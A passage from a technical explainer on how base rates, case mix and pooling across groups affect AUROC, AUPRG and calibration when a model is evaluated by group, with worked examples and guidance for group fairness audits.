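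*Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) expresses the result for evenly spread risks in terms of their standard deviation, SD:

AUROC = 1/2 + 0.29 × SD / (π(1 − π)).

With an SD of 0.1, AUROC is 0.62 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.68 at a base rate of 0.2. Stern also found a nearly linear relation for several other shapes of distribution. The relation does not hold when the spread is very wide, where the formula would give AUROCs above 1.

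The base rate sometimes matters little. If everybody's risk in the group with risks from 0 to 0.2 were halved, the base rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but AUROC would only fall from 0.685 to 0.675. When the outcome is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so AUROC depends almost entirely on the ratios between people's risks. It is therefore fair to call AUROC "largely independent" of the base rate for rare outcomes if the groups' risks differ by a constant factor, but not in general.

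Petersen and colleagues illustrate their position with two groups that have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 and identical ROC curves. The model's predictions equal the true risks, so it is calibrated in both groups. The example proves that a model can be calibrated in each group and have the same AUROC in both. But π(1 − π) is 2/9 in both groups, so the difference in base rates doesn't affect the comparison, and the two AUROCs are equal as long as the average difference in risk is the same.

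### What a gap in AUROC can mean

A gap may show that the model is worse for one group, but it may also reflect the case mix. Equal AUROCs are no more conclusive, as model A showed earlier. The same can happen with a model that does discriminate. Suppose that it scores these two groups:

- In the first, true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, and the model gives everybody their true risk.
- In the second, true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the model can recognise only the quarter of people with the highest risks. It gives them a score of 0.875 and everyone else 0.375.

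The model is calibrated in both groups and has an AUROC of 0.69 in each. But in the second group, people with a score of 0.375 have true risks anywhere from 0 to 0.75, and the highest possible AUROC is 0.83, well above the model's.

Even if an evaluator could show that a model reaches the highest possible AUROC in both groups, a gap between them could still be harmful, because the true risk depends on the features the model receives. Suppose that 20% of the 60-year-olds in each of two groups smoke, but only one group's records include smoking. The best score for everyone in the other group is 0.10. AUROC is 0.59 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, although the model makes the best use of the data it has about each. Fong and colleagues' remedy is right in this case, because recording smoking in the second group would close the gap.

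If the risks in a group really are similar, more data may not help much, but an evaluator cannot tell from an AUROC gap whether this is the case. Petersen and colleagues list missing features, too little training data, and noisier measurements or outcomes for some groups as causes of unequal performance.

### An example from emergency medicine

In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a performance gap between age groups, which case mix might explain. Their model, PRISM, combines a language model with heart recordings, laboratory results and other patient data. It predicts 1,443 outcomes for emergency patients, including diagnoses, admission to intensive care and death. The table shows its performance by age.

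| Age | Event rate | AUROC (95% interval) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.265 | 0.928 (0.887 to 0.948) | 0.096 |
| 40–54 | 0.416 | 0.924 (0.905 to 0.936) | 0.115 |
| 55–69 | 0.522 | 0.897 (0.875 to 0.914) | 0.138 |
| 70–84 | 0.565 | 0.887 (0.860 to 0.906) | 0.136 |
| 85 and over | 0.599 | 0.868 (0.825 to 0.892) | 0.173 |

AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 as the event rate rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Shafiq and colleagues say that this pattern is consistent with differences in case mix but does not establish them as the cause. Their caution is justified because calibration error also rose with age, so the model may actually be worse for older patients. The test data contained about as many negative as positive cases for each outcome, so the event rates differ from those of an ordinary emergency department.

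They also report a correlation of −0.78 between event rate and AUROC across groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity. They calculated it without Hispanic and Latino patients, who had the lowest AUROC (0.822) despite a fairly low event rate. Including them would weaken the correlation to about −0.32. There were only 511 of these patients and the interval for their AUROC is wide, but excluding the one group that does not fit the pattern makes it look much stronger than it is.

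### AUPRG favours the group with the rarer outcome

Because AUPRG depends on the base rate even when the ROC curve stays the same, it does not solve the problem of unequal base rates. Suppose that a model has the ROC curve of model E from earlier, FPR = TPR⁴, in three groups. The weight formula for AUPRG then gives

AUPRG = 1 − π(1 + π)/2.

| Base rate | AUROC | AUPRG | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.84 |
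| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.945 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.26 |

As the outcome becomes rarer, AUPR falls because precision falls at every recall, while AUPRG rises. The model would therefore look worst for the group with the rarest outcome if an evaluator compared the groups by AUPR, and best for that group if they used AUPRG.

AUPRG rises in this way for any concave ROC curve, meaning one that never gets steeper from left to right. The proof has two steps. AUPRG is a weighted average of precision gain, 1 − FPR/TPR, over recalls from π to 1, and the share of the weight on recalls below t is

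(1 − π/t) / (1 − π).

For any t between π and 1, this share increases as π decreases. On a concave curve, precision gain never increases as recall rises. A lower base rate therefore gives more weight to low recalls, where precision gain is highest, and this raises the average. AUPRG stays the same only if precision gain is constant, as it is for random scores.

The result holds for every calibrated model, because calibration makes the ROC curve concave. The slope of the curve at a score r is r/(1 − r) × (1 − π)/π, which decreases as r falls. Without concavity, AUPRG can rise or fall as the base rate decreases. In the earlier example, where 2% of the negative cases outranked every positive case, it first rose and then fell to −9.0.

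Williams shows that a change in the base rate affects recall gain but not precision gain, so each point on the plot moves sideways. At a recall of 0.5, for example, recall gain is 0 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.89 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.01. These sideways shifts change the area under the curve.

The effect can be large at moderate base rates too. Two groups with the same ROC curve, FPR = TPR⁴, and base rates of 0.45 and 0.25 have AUPRGs of 0.67 and 0.84. Petersen and colleagues report AUPRG by group for a model of reoffending among young people in Catalonia, of whom 34% reoffended overall. If the base rates of their groups differ as much as 0.45 and 0.25, an AUPRG gap of 0.17 could arise even if the groups' ROC curves were identical.

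Case mix affects AUPRG as well. For models that predict every true risk exactly, AUPRG is 0.68 if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0.13 if they run from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.51 if they run from 0 to 0.2. AUPRG therefore has the same weakness as AUROC for comparing groups, and it also depends on the base rate, which AUROC does not.

### Recalculating at one base rate

The reference base rate of Siblini and colleagues, π₀, removes the extra dependence if the evaluator uses the same value for every group. To calculate precision at π₀, they multiply the number of false positives by a constant:

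precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + c·FP), where c = π/(1 − π) × (1 − π₀)/π₀.

Suppose a threshold gives 30 true positives and 90 false positives in a group with a base rate of 0.01, so ordinary precision is 0.25. With a π₀ of 0.1, c is 1/11, so the 90 false positives count as 8.2 and the adjusted precision is 0.79. With the same π₀, the ROC curve FPR = TPR⁴ has an AUPRG of 0.945 in every group.

Siblini and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with base rates from 0.5 down to 0.001. The ordinary AUPR, AUPRG and F1 changed considerably, while the versions with a fixed π₀ hardly changed. On real card-fraud data with a base rate of 0.0017, the formula for AUPR gave almost the same results as repeatedly removing random cases until the base rate equalled π₀. The formula is quicker and avoids random variation between samples.

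*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) also advises against discarding cases to reach a desired base rate. It recommends estimating the true and false positive rates from as much data as possible, then calculating precision at any chosen base rate. It shows that the base rate can change which of two models has the higher AUPR. A different model could therefore appear better in each group, even if each model's ROC curve is the same in both groups.

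The calculation gives an uncertain result when there is little data. Brabec and colleagues prove that relative errors in the true and false positive rates limit how accurately precision can be known. Suppose a threshold has a true positive rate of 0.6 and produces 10 false positives among 10,000 negative cases. At a base rate of 0.001, the estimated precision is 0.38. But with so few false positives, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, so precision could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.56, even if the true positive rate were known exactly.

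Choosing π₀ is also difficult. Siblini and colleagues recommend a value close to the actual base rate, so that the measure keeps its original emphasis, but no single value can be close to two very different base rates. On four data sets with base rates below 0.01, setting π₀ to 0.5 made the recalculated measures rank models more like AUROC than like the original measures.

Using the same π₀ for every group also doesn't correct for differences in case mix. AUPRG then depends only on the ROC curve, as AUROC does, but the ROC curve depends on how widely risks vary within each group.

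### Comparing AUROC with its expected value

An evaluator can use the formula for calibrated models to calculate each group's expected AUROC from its scores. In the ten-case test set, the average difference between two scores drawn at random (with replacement) is 0.321 and the mean score is 0.455. If the scores are calibrated, the expected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.321/(4 × 0.455 × 0.545) = 0.82. The observed AUROC is 0.83, though with only ten cases the close match is partly luck.

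*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020) extends this idea to the whole curve. It calculates the expected curve by counting each case partly as positive, with weight r equal to its score, and partly as negative, with weight 1 − r. The calculation does not use the actual outcomes, so the result is the ROC curve we would expect if the model were calibrated for these people.

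The example uses a model with a single normally distributed predictor and varies the predictor's spread, the strength of its link to the outcome, or both.

| New population | Observed AUROC | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predictor varies half as much | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Link is half as strong | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The observed AUROC is 0.641 in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the second, the model is still correct, but people's risks are more alike. In the third, the model's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low, which can be detected from the gap between observed and expected AUROC.

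The two curves can be almost identical even when the model is miscalibrated, for example when the odds for everybody are too high by the same factor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore also check that the mean score equals the base rate, and prove that this condition and matching curves together guarantee calibration in a large enough population.

The method also cannot detect missing information. If someone recalibrated the model in the third row, its expected AUROC would fall to 0.641 and match the observed value, although the predictor would still be less informative than in the original population. Similarly, the model that identifies only the quarter of people at highest risk has an expected AUROC of 0.69, the same as its observed value. Comparing observed and expected values shows how much of a gap between groups is due to miscalibration, but not whether the rest is due to case mix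 or to a model that has too little information about one group.

### Standardising the case mix

Epidemiologists often compare death rates in two countries after weighting the data so that both have the same age distribution. Pfohl and colleagues apply a similar idea to models. They weight the whole population so that some variable has the same distribution as in one group, and then compare the model's performance on the weighted population and on the group. If the model performs similarly on both, differences in that variable can explain the group's result.

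In the smoking example, the population in which half the people smoke has an AUROC of 0.61. Weighting its members so that smokers make up a fifth lowers the AUROC to 0.59, the same as in the population where a fifth of people smoke. The difference in smoking rates therefore explains the whole gap in AUROC.

The right variable to match on depends on why the groups differ. If the model does not use group membership, matching the features is enough under covariate shift, and matching the outcomes is enough under label shift. If the model gives the best possible prediction for each group, matching the scores explains the gap, whatever its cause. Matching on scores in effect tests whether cases with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group.

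Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another whether they had public health insurance. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the features improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

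Under covariate shift, even a very poor model that ignores group membership will pass this comparison after matching on features. Suppose a model predicts badly for people over 80 because its training data included few of them. A group with many people over 80 will have worse results, and weighting by age will fully explain the gap. This explanation is correct, but it does not justify the model's performance, since better training might have prevented the errors. The method also needs people with similar features in both groups. If a person's group can almost be determined from the features, few people can be compared.

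### Comparing whole curves

The evaluator should also plot each group's ROC curve and mark the point for the threshold in use. Case mix affects both the curves and their areas, but the plot can show differences that are not visible in the areas. For example, Sutariya and Petersen's chest X-ray model had significantly different specificity between racial groups in recognising X-rays without disease, but its AUROC did not differ significantly. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the same threshold put the two groups at different points on them.

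If two groups have the same ROC curve but different base rates, and their scores are calibrated, they will have different true and false positive rates at the same threshold. For example, if the curve is FPR = TPR⁴, a threshold of 0.5 flags 63% of positive cases and 16% of negative cases in a group with a base rate of 0.5. In a group with a base rate of 0.1, it flags 30% of positive cases and 0.8% of negative cases.

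That may not explain the X-ray result, because Sutariya and Petersen selected similar numbers of positive cases for each race and condition. If the scores had been calibrated, groups with similar base rates and similar curves would have been near the same point. The scores may instead have been too high or too low for one group in this test set. A reliability diagram for each group would show whether they were.

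## Interpreting one AUROC for a mixed population

Studies often report a single AUROC for a test set that contains several groups. This pooled AUROC also compares positive cases from one group with negative cases from another, so it can be much higher or much lower than the AUROC within any of the groups.

### Within-group and cross-group pairs

Let A_gh be the probability that a random positive case from group g scores higher than a random negative case from group h, with a tie counting as half. Then

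pooled AUROC = Σ p_g · n_h · A_gh,

where the sum runs over all combinations of g and h, p_g is group g's share of all positive cases, and n_h is group h's share of all negative cases. If g and h are the same group, A_gh is that group's own AUROC. If they are different groups, A_gh is the xAUC, a measure that Kallus and Zhou proposed in *The fairness of risk scores beyond classification* (2019). With two groups the sum has four terms, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out in full: two within-group AUROCs and an xAUC for each direction. Some fairness researchers want the two xAUCs to be similar. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) gives "inter-group pairwise fairness" as another name for this criterion.

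The weights depend on the groups' sizes and base rates. If s_g is group g's share of the population,

p_g = s_g·π_g/π and n_h = s_h·(1 − π_h)/(1 − π).

A group with a high base rate supplies most of the positive cases, and a group with a low base rate supplies most of the negative ones. If all groups have the same base rate, their weights in the positive-negative pairs depend only on their sizes. In that case, with ten groups of equal size, only 10% of the pairs compare cases within the same group, and the other 90% compare cases from different groups.

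### A high AUROC from base rates alone

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and a model assigns each person their group's base rate. The model is calibrated within each group but does not discriminate between members of the same group.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | A_gh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rate group | High-rate group | 250,000 | 32.9% | 0.5 |
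| High-rate group | Low-rate group | 495,000 | 65.1% | 1 |
| Low-rate group | High-rate group | 5,000 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Low-rate group | Low-rate group | 9,900 | 1.3% | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.5 × 0.342 + 0.651 = 0.82, although it is 0.50 within each group.

For two groups of equal size, the formula for calibrated models gives the pooled AUROC of a base-rate-only model directly:

AUROC = 1/2 + |π₁ − π₂| / (8π(1 − π)).

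Ranking people by group membership alone gives a pooled AUROC of 0.66 for two equally sized groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.72 for base rates of 0.1 and 0.01. Evaluators can use the figure for their groups' base rates as a baseline. In the second case, a model with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 ranks people less well than group membership does.

The table also shows that the low-rate group has little effect on the pooled AUROC. If the model ranked that group perfectly but still scored all of its members below the high-rate group, the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.822 to 0.829.

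Whether an AUROC of 0.82 is misleading depends on how the model is used. If a prevention programme has 200 places for these 2,000 people and fills them by score, every place goes to the high-rate group, and the programme reaches about 100 people who would otherwise have the outcome. A lottery would reach about 51. But the scores would not help a clinic that treats only one of the groups identify which of its patients are at higher risk.

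Medical studies that combine patients from several hospitals or trials face the same problem. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) predicts whether treatment before surgery will make a tumour disappear completely. This response is more common in some cohorts than others, so a model could get a high pooled AUROC by recognising which cohort a patient came from. The study therefore calculates AUROC within each cohort and combines the results with a random-effects model, a weighted average that allows the true AUROC to differ between cohorts.

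### Recalibration by group changes the pooled figure

Applying the same strictly increasing recalibration to everyone leaves AUROC unchanged. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) point out in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that using a different one for each group can change the pooled ranking, and therefore the pooled AUROC.

The medical test from the previous section has an AUROC of 0.85 in each of two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1. If the groups are the same size and the test result is used as the score, the pooled AUROC is also 0.85. Calibrating the score by group leaves each group's AUROC at 0.85 but raises the pooled AUROC to 0.91, because the same test result now gets a higher score in the group with the higher base rate.

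The recalibration also moves the xAUCs apart. Both were 85% before it. Now a person with the disease in the high-rate group outranks a healthy person in the low-rate group 98% of the time, but a person with the disease in the low-rate group outranks a healthy person in the high-rate group only 72% of the time. Correct probabilities can therefore produce a gap between xAUCs, and closing that gap can require scores that are wrong for at least one group.

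### Perfect within every group, poor overall

Pooling can also make a model look worse. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a case with three equal groups, each with a base rate of 0.5. The scores below have the same order as theirs.

| Group | Score of negative cases | Score of positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

AUROC is 1 within each of the three groups. A third of all positive-negative pairs have both members in the same group, and these are all in the right order. In the other two thirds, the member from the higher-numbered group always gets the higher score, which is right half the time. The pooled AUROC is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. With ten such groups it would be 0.55.

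If a model is calibrated within each group and ranks each group perfectly, all its scores must be 0 or 1, so the pooled AUROC is also 1. When groups have similar base rates, a pooled AUROC well below the within-group AUROCs suggests that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups.

Movahhedrad and colleagues use the example to show that checking groups separately is not enough to compare two models. Suppose a second model has an AUROC of 0.71 in every group and every mix of groups. The model in the table has a higher AUROC within each group and an AUROC of at least 0.75 on every mix of two groups, but its AUROC is below 0.71 when all three groups are equally common.

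### Reversals among confidence scores for a language model

Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to see whether such reversals occur in real data. The questions came from four collections: exam questions (MMLU), questions about a text (CoQA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). Each answer had 35 uncertainty scores, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. These scores form 595 pairs to compare.

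They split the answers into a discovery half and a confirmation half, and searched for mixes of the four tasks that would reverse each comparison. On the confirmation half, one score had the higher AUROC within every task in 239 comparisons, but in 66 of these the other score had the higher pooled AUROC for some mix. They found 62 such reversals on the discovery half, and 55 of them also appeared on the confirmation half with the same mix.

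In one comparison, the probability a language model gave to its whole answer predicted errors better than a measure of agreement among repeated answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.014 higher within every task and 0.080 higher when the tasks were equally common, but 0.079 lower with another mix of tasks. Replacing about 13% of an equal mix with questions from other tasks was enough to put it 0.01 behind on the discovery half of the data, compared with about 17% on the confirmation half.

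The search allowed every possible mix, including ones that no user would encounter. Among the discovery-half comparisons in which neither score won every task, 419 depended on the mix. Requiring each task to supply at least 5% of the questions reduced this to 350. The counts describe only these saved answers and do not allow for sampling error. Checking all mixes of two tasks would have found every reversal in these data, so none appeared only when three or more tasks were mixed, although such reversals are possible.

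Many of the reversals depend on what counts as a correct answer. The original marks for CoQA required an answer to match the reference text exactly, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. Movahhedrad and colleagues repeated the analysis with task-specific marking rules and with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether two texts agree. Only 13 of the 62 discovery reversals held on the confirmation half under all three ways of marking. In one comparison, a score that was 0.12 behind under the original marks was 0.22 ahead under the task-specific rules and 0.31 ahead with AlignScore. Automatic marking can be wrong, and nobody checked these answers by hand, so 66 is a poor estimate of how many reversals would remain with correct labels.

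### What aligning the scores achieves

The uncertainty scores had very different ranges in different tasks. For the median method, the share of answers scoring below one cut-off differed by 79 percentage points between two tasks. Score comparisons across tasks then mostly reflect which task each question came from.

Movahhedrad and colleagues removed these differences by converting each score to its rank within its task, using the discovery half to fit the conversion. On the confirmation half, all 66 reversals disappeared. They added this test after the main analysis, but a theorem explains the result. If each method's scores have the same distribution in every group, the difference between two methods' pooled AUROCs is

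D = Σ s_g·π_g(1 − π_g)·D_g / (π(1 − π)),

where D_g is the difference within group g. No weight is negative, so a method that wins in every group also wins in every mix. The overall ranking of methods can still depend on the mix when different methods win in different tasks, as it did in 347 of the 595 comparisons after alignment.

Alignment discards the scores' information about differences between groups. It would make all the base-rate-only model's scores equal, reducing the pooled AUROC from 0.82 to 0.50. Aligned scores also have the same mean in every group, so they cannot be calibrated within every group when base rates differ. Alignment is suitable for comparing methods, but it would make a risk score worse for use across groups.

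### Steadier results for images

In a second experiment, Movahhedrad and colleagues tested four confidence scores for the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a collection of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The classifier's error rate ranged from 25% to 93%, depending on the type and severity of the corruption. They compared all six pairs of scores at three levels of severity, making 18 comparisons.

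With the corruptions grouped into four families, 15 comparisons on the discovery images had one score that won in every family. On the confirmation images, all 15 winners stayed ahead under every mix of families. With the 15 corruption types treated as separate groups, the same score won in every group in 14 comparisons. In ten of these, the winner stayed ahead under every mix. One reversed by at least 0.05, and three remained unresolved.

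The result is probably better because all four scores come directly from the outputs of one classifier doing one task, so their scales vary less between groups. Aligning the scores left the counts unchanged, which fits this explanation. But the comparison covers only one classifier and far fewer methods than the 35 in the language experiment.

### When a better model makes its checker look worse

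The mix can also change within a single task. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a language model whose answers must meet two requirements, F and M. A checker scores each answer for requirement F only, but the developers test the checker against overall success. Its AUROC is then

AUROC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross,

where q is the share of failed answers that meet F and fail only M. A_own compares successful answers with those that fail F, which is the checker's job. A_cross compares them with answers that fail only M, which the checker was never meant to recognise. As in the pooled AUROC, the measure averages different kinds of pairs, but here the groups are kinds of failure.

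A perfect checker that gives 1 to every answer that meets F and 0 to the rest has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5. Its AUROC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls as the language model learns to meet F.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, where F was the required answer format. Further training raised the share of successful answers from 30% to 65% and the share in that format from 42% to 98%. For 1,000 answers, those rates give the following counts.

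| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 302 | 647 |
| Right format but unsuccessful | 118 | 333 |
| Wrong format | 580 | 20 |
| q | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| AUROC of a perfect format checker | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The AUROC of their trained checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but its A_own hardly changed, from 0.997 to 0.995. The checker was therefore about as good at spotting format errors as before.

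The same test can also favour a worse checker. In another task, where F was the feasibility of an engine, 97% of failures met F after training. A perfect feasibility checker had an AUROC of 0.515, while an imperfect one had 0.532, because its scores happened to carry a little information about the other requirement. This reversal occurs when q exceeds

q* = (loss in A_own) / (loss in A_own + gain in A_cross).

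The imperfect checker's A_own was 0.034 lower and its A_cross 0.019 higher, so q* was 0.64. On GSM8K the trained checker's A_cross was below 0.5, and no value of q would have made it score higher than a perfect checker.

Developers who see AUROC fall might retrain the checker on the language model's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński found in an experiment with electrocardiograms that this made the checker worse at its own task and led to more violations of the requirement. Keeping enough answers that fail F in the training data prevented the damage. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any existing system retrains its checkers in exactly this way. The problem also disappears if developers test the checker against separate labels for F, on data that still contain enough answers that fail F.

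### Which measures average over groups

A measure is collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the groups, so that it always lies between the lowest and highest group values. AUROC is not collapsible, as the pooled values of 0.82 and 0.67 show. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) study this property for medical models in *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI*, and Movahhedrad and colleagues cite that paper's division of AUROC into within-group and cross-group parts.

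The definitions of the other measures show how each of them behaves when the same threshold applies to everyone.

| Measure | How the group values combine |
|---|---|
| Brier score, net benefit | Average weighted by group size |
| True positive rate | Average weighted by number of positive cases |
| False positive rate | Average weighted by number of negative cases |
| Precision | Average weighted by number of flagged cases |
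| O:E ratio | Average weighted by expected number of positive cases |
| Expected calibration error | At most the size-weighted average, if the bins are the same |
| AUROC, AUPR, AUPRG | Not an average of the group values |

Calibration error can be lower overall than in any group because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model gives everyone a score of 0.3, and two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the error is 0.1 in each group and 0 overall.

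Even on a collapsible measure, a model can be better in every group but worse overall if the group weights depend on the model. Suppose model X flags 10 people in a high-rate group, of whom 9 are positive, and 90 in a low-rate group, of whom 27 are positive. Model Y flags 90 in the high-rate group, of whom 72 are positive, and 10 in the low-rate group, of whom 2 are positive. X has higher precision in both groups, 0.90 against 0.80 and 0.30 against 0.20. But its overall precision is 0.36, compared with 0.74 for Y, because most of the people it flags are in the low-rate group. The Brier score and the true and false positive rates use the same group weights for every model on a given test set, so a model that is better on one of these measures in every group is also better on it overall.

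### Which AUROC answers the question

Pooled AUROC is appropriate when a single list or threshold covers everybody, as when a company sends the least certain answers to a human reviewer, whatever subject the answers are about. The evaluator should then also report how each group's positive cases rank against all negative cases. For the base-rate-only model, a positive case in the high-rate group outranks 83% of all negative cases on average, and one in the low-rate group outranks only 33%. The pooled AUROC of 0.82 hides this difference because 98% of the positive cases are in the high-rate group.

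When people compare cases only within a group, the within-group AUROCs are the relevant ones. For example, a hospital may rank only its own patients, or a company may set a separate threshold for each task. Case mix can still make these AUROCs differ between groups.

The macro-average is the plain mean of the within-group AUROCs. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider it suitable when users rank cases only within each task, since it omits cross-task comparisons. It gives every group the same weight, so a noisy estimate from a small group counts as much as a precise one from a large group. If AUROC is 0.9 in the high-rate group of the example and 0.6 in the low-rate group, the macro-average is 0.75. Weighting by the number of within-group pairs would give 0.89, because nearly all of those pairs are in the high-rate group.

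"Pooled" means different things in different studies, so readers have to check how each one uses it. In the breast cancer study, a pooled AUROC is a random-effects average of the AUROCs within each cohort, so it includes no pairs of patients from different cohorts. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) compares methods of prompting language models to predict death from 11 cancers. It reports a mean AUROC for each method, weighting every cancer equally, and a pooled difference in AUROC between two methods, estimated from the same patients within each cancer. It warns that this pooled difference need not equal the difference between the two means.

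When a benchmark's users will have different mixes of cases, the most useful results to publish are the full set of A_gh values and each group's base rate. For four tasks, that means 16 probabilities and four base rates. Users can then put their own share of each task into the formula to calculate the pooled AUROC for their mix, as long as their cases within each task resemble the benchmark's.

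## Auditing a model group by group

A group audit checks whether a risk model works for each group of people or cases it will score. The auditor names the intended use and the groups, sets a minimum group size, and reports calibration and discrimination for each group with intervals and curves. The auditor then tests the differences between groups, correcting for the number of comparisons. The auditor examines decisions at the threshold in use last, because a gap in error rates is hard to interpret without the earlier results.

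### Naming the use and the groups

A model's intended use determines which errors matter most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compare three uses in *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical models. For hospital readmission and sepsis, they give priority to avoiding missed cases. If a readmission model misses a patient, that patient goes home without extra support, and each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. For deaths in hospital, a false positive can also do serious harm, because it may prompt premature conversations with the family about the goals of treatment.

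The auditor also has to ask whether the recorded outcome is the right one. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used health-risk score that predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing the scores with recorded costs would not have revealed this.

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, and include both single attributes and combinations, such as young women. But the auditor can only choose groups that the available records identify. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used clustering to look for unrecorded groups in 22,281 chest X-rays. The worst of the 15 groups it found had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.82 for the worst group based on recorded attributes. However, the clustering used the model's own predictions, and the worst group consisted largely of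 images with high scores. Cases with similar scores are hard to rank, so the clustering probably produced part of the gap.

### How large a group has to be

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for groups in which models of patient mortality performed unusually well or badly, then measured performance in those groups again on separate data. Requiring at least 50 people per group was a practical balance between getting stable results and keeping enough groups.

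A group's total size can be misleading, because the true positive rate depends only on the positive cases. A group of 100 with a base rate of 0.1 has ten positive cases. If the model flags seven of them, the 95% interval for the true positive rate is 0.40 to 0.89. The audit should therefore set separate minimums for the number of positive and negative cases.

It also helps to calculate the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect. For a test at the 5% level that detects a gap of that size 80% of the time, this is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. Roy and colleagues tested their procedure on synthetic data for 16 diseases and 15 patient attributes. The number of diseases in which an attribute showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one detectable.

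If an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the groups may have been too small to show one.

### Intervals or tests

Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for each group and measure, along with curves, and letting experts in the field decide which differences matter. For calibration they use their debiased error, because the ordinary error makes calibration look worse in small groups.

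Separate intervals are easy to misread, however. Suppose two groups have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.78, each with a standard error of 0.025. Their intervals, 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.73 to 0.83, overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.15, which excludes zero. An auditor making a claim about a difference should therefore calculate an interval for the difference or test it.

Sutariya and Petersen test each group against its complement, which they define as the people who differ from the group on every attribute that defines it. For example, the complement of women under 25 is men aged 25 or over, so the test leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 or over. Testing 41 groups this way requires 41 tests, whereas comparing every pair would require 820.

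The choice of complement affects which gaps the test can find. If a model has an AUROC of 0.70 for everyone under 25 and 0.80 for everyone older, comparing young women with older men shows the full gap of 0.10. But if AUROC is 0.70 for young women and older men and 0.80 for the other two groups, the same comparison shows no gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* instead compares each group with all remaining cases. That comparison would probably find the gap in the second example, but it would understate the gap in the first, because the remaining cases would include young men, whose AUROC is also 0.70.

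### The permutation test

Sutariya and Petersen use a permutation test that works for any measure. For AUROC, it has three steps:

1. Calculate the difference in AUROC between the group and its complement, and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, so that each case keeps its score and outcome but may change sides, and calculate the same ratio again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as the original one.

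Dividing by the standard error, which statisticians call studentizing, is essential because an auditor wants to know only whether the AUROCs are equal. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a permutation test on the plain difference tests whether the two groups are identical in every respect, including their base rates.

The plain test can fail badly when base rates differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have the same ROC curve, but one has 20 positive cases and the other 500. The first group's AUROC is very uncertain because it depends on so few positive cases. Shuffling gives each group about 260 positive cases, so the shuffled differences in AUROC are much too small. If positive and negative cases contribute equally to the uncertainty, the standard deviation of the real difference is 2.3 times that of the shuffled differences.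 A test at the 5% level would then falsely report a difference about 39% of the time.

Studentizing corrects for this in large samples. It requires a standard error, which DeLong's formula gives quickly for AUROC. The bootstrap works for other measures but is slow, because the program has to repeat it for every shuffle.

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling positive and negative cases separately, which preserves each group's base rate. This version is exact if the features of positive cases have the same distribution in both groups, and those of negative cases do too. When base rates differ, scores that are calibrated by group cannot have matching distributions for both positive and negative cases, so the studentized test is the safer general choice.

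### Correcting for many comparisons

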